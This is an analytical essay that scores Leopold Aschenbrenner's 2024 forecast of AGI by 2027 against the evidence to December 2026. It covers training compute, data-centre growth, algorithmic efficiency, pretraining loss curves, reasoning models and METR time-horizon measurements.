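# Leopold Aschenbrenner's "counting the OOMs" projection of AGI by 2027, scored against the record to December 2026

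## What the chapter claimed and how it can be scored

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. Until recently he had worked on an OpenAI team that studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. In the essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He reached that date by extending past trends in computing power and training methods, which he called "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude).

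He has since put money behind the forecast through his hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP. The fund lost most of its value in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*) but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner told investors in a letter of 24 November 2026 that AI could make about three years of progress in 2027. He has a financial interest in investors agreeing with him, so the letter is weak evidence for the original forecast.

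### Orders of magnitude, effective compute and unhobbling

An OOM is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten. Half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, two OOMs are a factor of 100, and five are a factor of 100,000. Multiplying factors means adding their OOMs, so growth from different sources can be combined into one total.

Suppose a lab trains a new model with ten times the computation it used for the last one. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training, has grown by 1 OOM. If the lab has also found a method that reaches the same performance with about a third of the computation, that adds 0.5 OOM of algorithmic efficiency. The model's effective compute has then grown by 1.5 OOMs, a factor of about 32, although the chips did only ten times the work. GPT-4, the OpenAI model from which Aschenbrenner starts counting, took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train, so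 two OOMs of hardware growth alone would mean a training run of about 2.1×10^27 FLOP.

Unhobbling is Aschenbrenner's word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. One of his examples is GPT-4's performance on a set of agent tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The base model alone succeeded 5% of the time. The same model succeeded 20% of the time after OpenAI tuned it for release, and nearly 40% with better tuning, tools and software to organise its attempts.

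### The argument as premises

The reasoning in Situational Awareness has four parts:

1. Between GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 OOMs, and unhobbling turned a text predictor into a chatbot.
2. A further 3 to 6 OOMs, with a best guess of about 5, will arrive by the end of 2027.
3. Models get reliably better with each OOM of effective compute.
4. The growth up to GPT-4 took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, so a second jump of that size, with unhobbling from chatbot to agent, could reach AGI.

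Aschenbrenner's figure for past growth is the sum of two estimates. The first, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, is that raw training compute grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. The second is that better algorithms contributed another 1 to 2 OOMs. This estimate is less certain because the leading labs had stopped publishing their efficiency gains, so he had to infer them from prices and scattered papers.

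Researchers can measure growth in compute and efficiency, at least roughly, both before and after GPT-4. They can also measure how much each OOM improves a model on a narrow task, by plotting how well it predicts text, or how often it solves a set of coding problems, against the compute used to train it. Aschenbrenner cites OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which show coding performance rising consistently over six OOMs. But no such plot shows how many OOMs separate one school year from the next.

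The conclusion also depends on the scale from preschooler to high-schooler, which is an analogy. The chart that critics focused on shows effective compute on the left axis and stages of human education on the right. A day after publication, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2024) replied in *AGI by 2027?* that this double axis "presupposes its own conclusion". He wrote that GPT-4 did some things better than a smart high-schooler, some worse, and very few reliably. Trent Kannegieter (2024) made the same objection in *AI Timelines and National Security*, noting that few teenagers can write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but a lawyer can trust almost any of them not to invent court cases for a brief.

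Some of Kannegieter's other evidence soon became outdated. He argued that language models cannot reason, citing their failures at arithmetic with long numbers. By autumn 2025, AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) was counting an AI gold-medal performance at the International Math Olympiad as the biggest surprise since the essay appeared. But the complaint about the axis does not depend on those examples, because a system can win mathematics medals and still have no definite place on a scale of childhood stages.

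Aschenbrenner conceded a good deal of this in advance. He called comparisons between AI and human intelligence "difficult and flawed", and this one "highly imperfect". He also granted that GPT-4 was uneven, but attributed most of its gaps to hobbling and held that the raw intelligence was mostly there. That defence makes the school label very hard to refute, because any failure at a task a high-schooler can do can be attributed to hobbling. The caveats also don't provide another way to infer from OOMs which jobs AI could do. The critics have the stronger argument here. The forecast's endpoint is still testable, because people can check whether a system does a researcher's job without deciding what age of child it resembles.

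### Checking the sum

Aschenbrenner judged 2 further OOMs from hardware "very likely" by the end of 2027, with a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He thought 3 "plausible", with a cluster costing $100 billion or more. He expected 1 to 3 OOMs from algorithms, with a best guess of 2.

| OOMs after GPT-4, by end of 2027 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 2 | 2 | 3 |
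| Algorithms | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The ends of the range match his published 3 to 6 OOMs, but his best guess of about 5 implies ten times as much effective compute as the central values give.

The total reaches 5 OOMs if we assume the larger cluster, but a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", dates a cluster of that size to about 2028. The total also comes to about 5 if we count over a longer period. At half an OOM a year each from hardware and algorithms, it is about 4.8 OOMs from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, or about 5.4 from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. Both periods are longer than the four years in Aschenbrenner's phrase "~5 OOMs in 4 years".

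The missing OOM affects two parts of the forecast. Aschenbrenner wrote that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading lab in 2027 could train an equivalent model in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so this would require slightly more than 5 OOMs; with 4, training would take 13 minutes. More seriously, he estimated that the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was at least 4.5 OOMs, so 4 would not be enough for a second jump of that size. Only the larger cluster, the longer count or better algorithms than his best guess would close the gap.

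Unhobbling might also close the shortfall, but Aschenbrenner gives figures only for single techniques and no overall total. Having a model reason step by step can be worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics problems, and an Epoch AI survey found that several such techniques typically gave gains of 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks. He writes that it is "hard to put these on a unified effective compute scale" and says only that the gains are at least roughly as large as those from hardware or from algorithms. Without a total, unhobbling could be credited after the fact with filling a shortfall of any size, which is a good reason to leave it out of the sum and judge it by what models can do.

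### Two definitions of AGI and no probability

Aschenbrenner uses two definitions of AGI in Situational Awareness. In the narrower one, AGI is a system that could "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer". In the wider one, AI systems can automate "basically all cognitive jobs", by which he means every job that a person could do remotely. A system that runs machine-learning experiments unaided but cannot reliably keep a company's accounts would meet only the narrower definition. He connects the two definitions by predicting that automated researchers would quickly solve whatever problems remained.

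Both definitions concern ability, so neither a hospital's reluctance to use AI nor high sales of AI products would affect the score. Aschenbrenner allowed that robotics might take longer and that regulation or social choices might slow adoption in medicine and law. His closest thing to a practical test is the "drop-in remote worker", an agent that a company can onboard like a new employee and that completes projects lasting weeks on its own.

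Aschenbrenner attaches no probability to any of this. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" at the start of the chapter, writes "We are on course for AGI by 2027" near its end, and says in an addendum only that the most likely year for AGI falls "later this decade or so". *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes an interview in which he explained that he was often "trying to tell the modal story", the single most likely course of events, while remaining very uncertain. The most likely of many stories can still be improbable, so if 2027 ends without AGI, that will not strictly refute "strikingly plausible". Because he gave no probability, nobody will be able to calculate how well calibrated the claim was.

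Aschenbrenner hedged the forecast explicitly, writing that "the error bars are large". He saw "a very real chance things stall out" at the data wall, the point where labs run out of new internet text to train on. He also allowed that unhobbling might stop at "merely expert chatbots", that the long trends might break, and that a breakthrough could bring AGI earlier. Kannegieter objected that such qualifiers are less prominent than the much more definite headline claims. The objection is fair for this chapter, where the sentence about error bars directly follows the least qualified statement of the forecast.

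### The scoring rule and the earlier scorecards

The projected growth rates can be judged now. At half an OOM a year from March 2023, hardware and algorithms would each gain about 1.9 OOMs by early December 2026 and 2.4 by the end of 2027. The end of 2027 is still almost thirteen months away, so the right verdict on claims about that date is "not yet due", with a note on which way the evidence has moved.

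AGI Friday asked whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if the predicted jump in ability arrived but unhobbling supplied all of it. Scoring the parts separately resolves this, because he would be right about the date and wrong about how much base models would contribute.

Several people have already scored the essay, including Nathan Delisle, whose June 2025 audit checked the arithmetic for each driver. According to Edison's (2026) summary in *Situational Awareness*, Delisle found the pace "roughly supported", with individual models up to half an OOM above or below the line. This support is weaker than it sounds, because the hardware line had risen only 1.1 OOMs above GPT-4 by June 2025, and a model half an OOM below it is consistent with growth of less than 0.3 OOM a year.

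Delisle's audit grades unhobbling against a target of another "half-OOM per year". It prints the phrase as a quotation from Aschenbrenner, but those words are not in the chapter. The figure may be a reading of his remark that unhobbling gains were about as large as the others. Aschenbrenner set no such target, so the finding that unhobbling is on pace to meet it doesn't measure his accuracy.

Jamie Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, assessed the whole essay in March 2026. Harris had Claude, Anthropic's model, check the essay's main claims against evidence from the web, with two rounds of criticism from Google's Gemini. Investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of the forecast, and benchmark results were about level with it. AI revenue was behind, at $60 billion a year on the most generous count against a predicted $100 billion by the middle of 2026. The drop-in coworker had not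 arrived. Harris left AGI by 2027 "unresolved" and said it had looked implausible six months earlier but had since become more credible. When shown Delisle's audit a few weeks later, Harris called it the more careful of the two.

Dubach, weighing evidence up to 21 May 2026, found strong support for the forecasts about technology and infrastructure and little for those about politics. In one successful forecast from this chapter, Aschenbrenner expected models to master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions on which the best model then scored about 60%, within a generation or two. By May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 94.3%. Dubach also noted that many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards after its initial training, and that it is unclear how to count those gains in a calculation designed for base models.

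Edison, writing in June 2026 with an AI drafting part of the text, graded eight predictions: three on track, one wrong, two open (including AGI by 2027) and two too early to grade. An advantage of Edison's scorecard over the others is that it states in advance what would change each verdict. But its bar for AGI is lower than Aschenbrenner's. Edison will mark the prediction wrong if no system has automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by the start of 2028, whereas Aschenbrenner wrote of automating that work "fully".

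These verdicts partly depend on one another. Edison took the grade for growth rates from Delisle and the high revenue figure from Harris, and Claude did much of the research for both Harris and Edison. Their agreement that the inputs have grown roughly as predicted is therefore weaker evidence than a new measurement would be.

The most generous and most recent assessment comes from Stephen Witt's *New Yorker* profile of November 2026, quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026). Witt lists four of the essay's predictions as fulfilled: spending on AI infrastructure that rivals the US defence budget, Chinese spying on AI companies, trouble for traditional software firms, and AI that outperforms PhDs at intellectual tasks. He does not list an AI that can fully do a researcher's job.

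## Hardware and algorithms: how many OOMs have arrived

By early December 2026, Aschenbrenner's projection calls for about 1.9 OOMs more training compute than GPT-4 used and another 1.9 OOMs of algorithmic efficiency. The largest data centres have grown almost exactly as fast as he projected, while the largest known training runs have fallen behind. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency range from well below what he projected to far above it.

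### Training runs

The half-OOM-per-year line starts at GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 FLOP in March 2023. It passes 3×10^26 in July 2025, reaches 1.5×10^27 in early December 2026 and ends 2027 at about 5×10^27.

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5×10^26 FLOP, which is 1.4 OOMs above GPT-4 and 0.2 above the line for that date. Epoch still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and because the line has kept rising, the record is now half an OOM below it. Since GPT-4, the record has grown by an average of 0.37 OOM a year.

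In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI says it has little data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. A larger run may exist that no outsider knows about, so Grok 4's figure is a minimum for the industry's largest run.

The best recent information comes from Anthropic, and it suggests that training compute was below the projection. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that "Most of the Claude models we released this year" each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many of them much less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That threshold is less than 0.7 OOM above GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's projection had already reached 1.4 OOMs above GPT-4 at the start of 2026, so these models used at most about a fifth of the projected compute. *backslashN's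 Shortform* (2026) passes on a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text.

McCandlish wrote "most", and said the group includes models that pushed the frontier of capabilities. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. He considers a case in which Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3×10^26 FLOP, which would be 1.2 OOMs above GPT-4 but about half an OOM below the line for June. That figure is a guess, but it would have to be about three times as large to reach the line.

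Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to make time for security and alignment work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November, 机器之心 reports. The delay barely affects the score, because the line rises only about 0.06 OOM in six weeks and a run that starts in January 2027 can finish well before the end of that year. The run's size matters more. Nesov guesses 1.5×10^27 FLOP, having earlier expected 6×10^27 for a leading model of 2027. The earlier figure would have met the line's value for the end of 2027, but the new one would fall about half an OOM short.

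### Data centres

Aschenbrenner also expected the largest training cluster to have about 100,000 H100-equivalents and use 0.1 GW of power in 2024, then reach a million H100-equivalents and 1 GW in 2026. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the chip labs were mostly buying when he wrote.

The chapter's most accurate numerical forecast is for computing capacity, where the industry reached both waypoints on time. Epoch AI dates the first site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, to September 2024. By August 2026 the neighbouring Colossus 2 had about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, 946 MW of power for its computers and a capital cost of $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). The Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, draws slightly more power, 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by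 power capacity, 2026* (2026). Since August 2024 the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, or 0.52 OOM a year.

Aschenbrenner was forecasting clusters for training, but SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2. So having a million chips on one site does not mean that any lab can use them all for one model.

A three-month training run on all of Colossus 2 would reach Aschenbrenner's line. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining achieves 15 to 35% of a chip's maximum. At those rates, the run would use 1.3×10^27 to 3×10^27 FLOP, or 1.8 to 2.2 OOMs more than GPT-4. The shortfall in training runs therefore comes from how companies use and divide up their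 chips.

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, where the final runs' share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

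Serving customers takes another large part of a lab's computing capacity. OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, to some 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and in 2025 the company divided it roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final runs still took about a tenth of the research half, they would have had the equivalent of roughly 84,000 H100s, less than the largest single site had in late 2024. This figure is rough because it combines a share from one year with a total from the next, but it shows how a lab can add many more chips without making its training runs much larger.

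Aschenbrenner linked his higher hardware figure of 3 OOMs to a cluster costing $100 billion or more. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1.82 million H100-equivalents and $58 billion in the first quarter of 2027. If the record kept doubling every seven months at the same cost per H100-equivalent, some site would pass $100 billion in the second half of that year. But training on all its chips for three months would use at most about 8×10^27 FLOP on the assumptions above, or 2.6 OOMs. The cluster could therefore arrive on time and still not deliver 3 OOMs, unless the lab trained in less precise arithmetic, which newer chips perform much faster.

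### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute it took to reach the same level of performance at different dates. If a 2023 method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score and a 2025 method needs 10^24, efficiency has risen by 1 OOM in two years, or 0.5 OOM a year. Aschenbrenner took the rate of 0.5 OOM a year from Epoch AI's research on language models and extended it to 2027.

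A newer experiment found a rate about half as high. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of methods and text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44, which is 1.6 OOMs in six years, or 0.27 a year.

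Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about two million times less than GPT-4, and the result may not carry over to large models. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for models with more capacity. They also argue that better model designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small runs cannot reveal. Their experiments used only publicly known methods.

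*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) concluded that much of the past gain in algorithmic efficiency depended on scale. The move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves proportionally more compute in a large model than in a small one. This makes it risky to add up hardware and algorithmic gains as if they were independent. If efficiency improved quickly partly because training runs were growing quickly, slower growth in training runs would also slow efficiency gains.

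At the other extreme, the LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability has been falling by a median of 16 times a year and a mean of about 60. Those rates are 1.2 and 1.8 OOMs a year, at least twice Aschenbrenner's. But a lab that is catching up can learn from the leaders' published methods or train on the output of their models, and neither helps a lab already at the front. The estimate also leaves out closed models whose compute is unknown. One of them, OpenAI's o1, probably reached the level of xAI's Grok 3 earlier and with less compute, and including it would make the measured decline less steep.

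Anthropic's disclosure is indirect evidence for fast algorithmic progress. The Claude models that McCandlish described used less than five times GPT-4's compute, yet they are far more capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithms, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, as 机器之心 reports. However, the disclosure doesn't separate more efficient pretraining from reinforcement learning. Much of what reinforcement learning adds falls under unhobbling in Aschenbrenner's scheme, so crediting the whole gain to algorithms would count part of it twice.

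Falling prices are even weaker evidence. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by 47% a quarter over three years, or about 13-fold a year. That is 1.1 OOMs a year, but it measures the cost of using a model, while the chapter's line concerns the compute needed to train one. Cheaper chips, thinner profit margins and small models that imitate large ones also lower prices. The rate depends heavily on the performance level chosen, and Epoch AI elsewhere gives a range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Falling prices make it unlikely that efficiency has stalled, but they do not establish whether it is growing by 0.3 or 1 OOM a year.

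### Pretraining loss

A more direct test would look at base models, before reinforcement learning changes them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. No leading lab had shared such figures before. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

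Pretraining loss for OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, then hardly moved for almost three years. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a loss of 0.904. The newest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 has a loss of 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the public models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

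The flat stretch fits the projection poorly. The two half-OOM lines together would have added about 2.8 OOMs of effective compute between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, but OpenAI's base models show almost no sign of it. OpenAI may have used better algorithms to make its models smaller and cheaper at the same loss, which would leave the curve flat while efficiency rose. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after the base model was finished.

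Converting the later fall in loss into OOMs requires assumptions that change the answer by a factor of several. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the usual finding that loss falls as a power law in compute. A common form is L = E + A·C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is compute, E is a floor that more compute cannot lower, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. Converting a loss into effective compute requires knowing E and α, which can't be worked out from a list of losses and release dates.

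As an illustration, the drop from 0.91 to 0.761 needs only 0.8 OOM of effective compute with no floor and an exponent of 0.1, but 3.9 OOMs with a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.05. Aschenbrenner's lines predict 3.7 OOMs by now, so the curve is consistent with his forecast having come true or having failed badly.

METR also urges caution about inferring ability from the fall in loss. According to 机器之心, METR estimates the speed-up at 4 to 10 times but finds no comparable speed-up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The relation between loss and ability is therefore too unstable to convert one into the other.

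The measurements also have problems. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample from its own codebase, and it changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

Another explanation is specific to OpenAI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once, around March 2026. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Its loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.237 in released models, or about 0.022 a year. Counting Anthropic's best unreleased model, at 0.225, raises the recent rate to about 0.043. These numbers imply an acceleration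 of two and a half times at most, although 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as plunging in 2026. Much of OpenAI's sevenfold change was probably a recovery from its own delay in scaling up pretraining.

### The ledger so far

| OOMs above GPT-4, early December 2026 | Projected | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware (training compute) | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Algorithms | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 (assumed) | 4.5 |
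| Effective compute | 3.7 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

The totals come from unrounded figures. For hardware, the low value is the upper limit McCandlish gave for most 2026 Claude models, the middle value is Grok 4's, and the high value applies if some lab has secretly kept up with the line. For algorithms, the low value is Patel and Han's rate applied to the period from March 2023 to now, and the high value is the median catch-up estimate applied to the same period.

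The middle value for algorithms is Aschenbrenner's own 0.5 OOM a year, so using it to confirm his forecast would be circular. The middle total of 3.2 shows only that progress is about half an OOM behind his forecast if he was right about algorithms. The low total is less likely than it looks. If frontier models used so little compute, better methods must account for more of their improvement, so a low figure for hardware is a reason to expect a higher one for algorithms.

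On the public evidence, hardware is behind Aschenbrenner's projection. It is unknown whether algorithms, and therefore the total, are on track. This assessment is less favourable than the earlier scorecards' finding that the inputs were roughly on track.

### Training GPT-4 in a minute

Aschenbrenner claims that a leading lab in 2027 could train a GPT-4-level model in a minute, which would require a speed-up of about 130,000 times. Even if hardware and algorithms both stayed on trend until the end of 2027, training would take two minutes.

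With GPT-4's original methods, Colossus 2, today's largest site, would need 15 to 35 hours to perform 2.1×10^25 operations at 15 to 35% of its maximum speed. Algorithmic progress of half an OOM a year would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 73, bringing the time down to between 12 and 29 minutes. Finishing in one minute would require methods 900 to 2,100 times as efficient as the originals.

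That gain may already exist. Training a new model to GPT-4's level is catching up, so the high estimate applies, and 16-fold a year since March 2023 comes to more than 30,000-fold. But the arithmetic holds only if a lab can spread one small job perfectly across a million chips. Each training step depends on the result of the last, and chips need time to exchange results between steps. A lab is more likely to run dozens of GPT-4-sized jobs on such a site at the same time, as Epoch AI describes. The claim is not due until the end of 2027, and it is more plausible as a statement about total computing capacity than as a prediction of how long one training run would take.

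## From chatbot to agent: reasoning, computer use and memory

Aschenbrenner expected three changes to turn chatbots into agents: models would think for longer, operate a computer as a person does, and learn the context of a particular job. He counted all three as unhobbling. He also thought a shortage of new text to train on could stop progress before any of them produced results.

### The data wall

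Meta had already trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds over 100 trillion, but removing duplicates alone cuts that to about 30 trillion, only about twice what Meta used. Under the usual rule that training data should grow with the square root of compute, twice the text supports four times the compute, or 0.6 OOM. That is about 14 months of growth at half an OOM a year. Labs can repeat text, but Aschenbrenner cited research showing that the benefit almost vanished after 16 passes.

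Aschenbrenner guessed that labs would overcome the shortage of training data with synthetic data (text that models write for training), self-play and reinforcement learning. His precedent was AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated human games and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. A language model has no opponent to beat, so it needs some other signal of success.

A lab can train a pretrained model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model writes many attempts, including its reasoning, and a program checks the results. Training then reinforces the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers. Over many rounds, the model gets better at planning, noticing mistakes and trying another approach. It learns from its own attempts, so the lab doesn't need more web pages. OpenAI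 released o1, the first prominent model of this kind, in September 2024, three months after the essay. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, and a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. The first date is five months before o1, so timing alone can't show that reasoning models caused the change. Pretraining has also kept improving. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the company's figures as proof that pretraining can still improve. It isn't clear from the figures whether synthetic data, better filtering or something else caused the faster fall.

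Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that labs would get past the wall and that reinforcement learning would help. However, the method works best where a computer can check the answer, as it could for AlphaGo because every game of Go has a winner. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

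### The test-time ladder

In mid-2024, Aschenbrenner wrote, a model could use only a few hundred tokens of reasoning before it lost the thread. He imagined what would happen if it could use millions. Assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, he converted tokens into working time:

| Tokens a model can use well | Equivalent human effort | Extra test-time compute |
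|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None (mid-2024) |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Multiple months | 4 OOMs |

Each row covers a tenfold range, so the human times are approximate. Half an hour comes to 3,000 tokens, a workweek to 240,000 and three months to about 3 million.

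To express this as training compute, he used a result from the board game Hex. Andy Jones had found in 2021 that a smaller model could match one with 1 OOM more training compute if it used about 1.2 OOMs (16 times) more compute while playing. At that rate, 4 OOMs of test-time compute are equivalent to 4 ÷ 1.2, or about 3.3 OOMs of training compute. Aschenbrenner rounded this to 3 and compared it to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At the hardware trend of half an OOM a year, an increase of 3.3 OOMs would take more than six years.

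The exchange rate may not apply to language models. Hex has fixed rules and a definite winner, so it is easy to tell whether more search has found a better move, but a model writing a business plan has no such test. The exchange rate also treats thinking time as something a lab can add to a finished model without further training. Aschenbrenner noted that the models of 2024 became unreliable when they wrote for too long, and labs had to train models to reason before the extra tokens were much use.

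The ladder was a very good forecast of where progress would come from. Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with predicting a category of model that did not yet exist. Aschenbrenner deserves somewhat less credit than that, because he had worked at OpenAI until that spring and may have known about research that led to o1.

### How long a task models can finish

METR's time horizons are the nearest thing to a test of the ladder. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's results for three 2025 models: 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.

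METR updated its measurements in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a workweek, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is more than 17 times GPT-5's horizon. Thirteen more months at this pace would multiply the one-week horizon by about 12, bringing the "multiple months" at the top of the ladder within reach by the end of 2027.

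The headline horizon overstates the length of task a model can complete reliably. GPT-5's horizon fell from 137 minutes to 25 when METR required success 80% of the time rather than 50%. If the same ratio held, a model with a one-week horizon would complete tasks of about a day's work only 80% of the time, which is poor for an employee.

The growth rate of time horizons is also better established than their exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92.

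Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which covers 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes early growth in the horizon look more impressive than it was, but it matters less for progress since 2025, because o3's horizon was already well past 30 minutes.

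The ladder is based on how many tokens a model writes, while METR measures how long a person would need for the same task, so a one-week horizon does not mean that a model thinks for 240,000 tokens. A model can recall in a sentence what takes a person an afternoon to look up, or use a million tokens on a mistake that a person would spot at once. Its horizon can rise because each token is more useful or because it makes better use of additional tokens.

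METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional tokens, which could explain why benchmark scores have not followed pretraining loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) calls this a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed research note. If the hypothesis is right, it supports Aschenbrenner's mechanism. For now, the evidence supports his forecast of longer tasks, up to the workweek row of his table, better than his conversion of tokens into working time.

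### Equal pretraining loss, unequal ability

OpenAI built several models with almost the same pretraining loss, which makes it possible to estimate how much later training and longer thinking added. Kaplan compared them in his December 2026 response to Pachocki, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

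| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a better base model but lacked o3's training in reasoning, and it scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. If the score rose in proportion to the fall in loss, matching o3 through pretraining alone would have required a loss of about 0.84. The scores of three versions of Claude Sonnet rose less, from 130 to 133 to 140, at nearly the same loss. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on ability but no upper bound.

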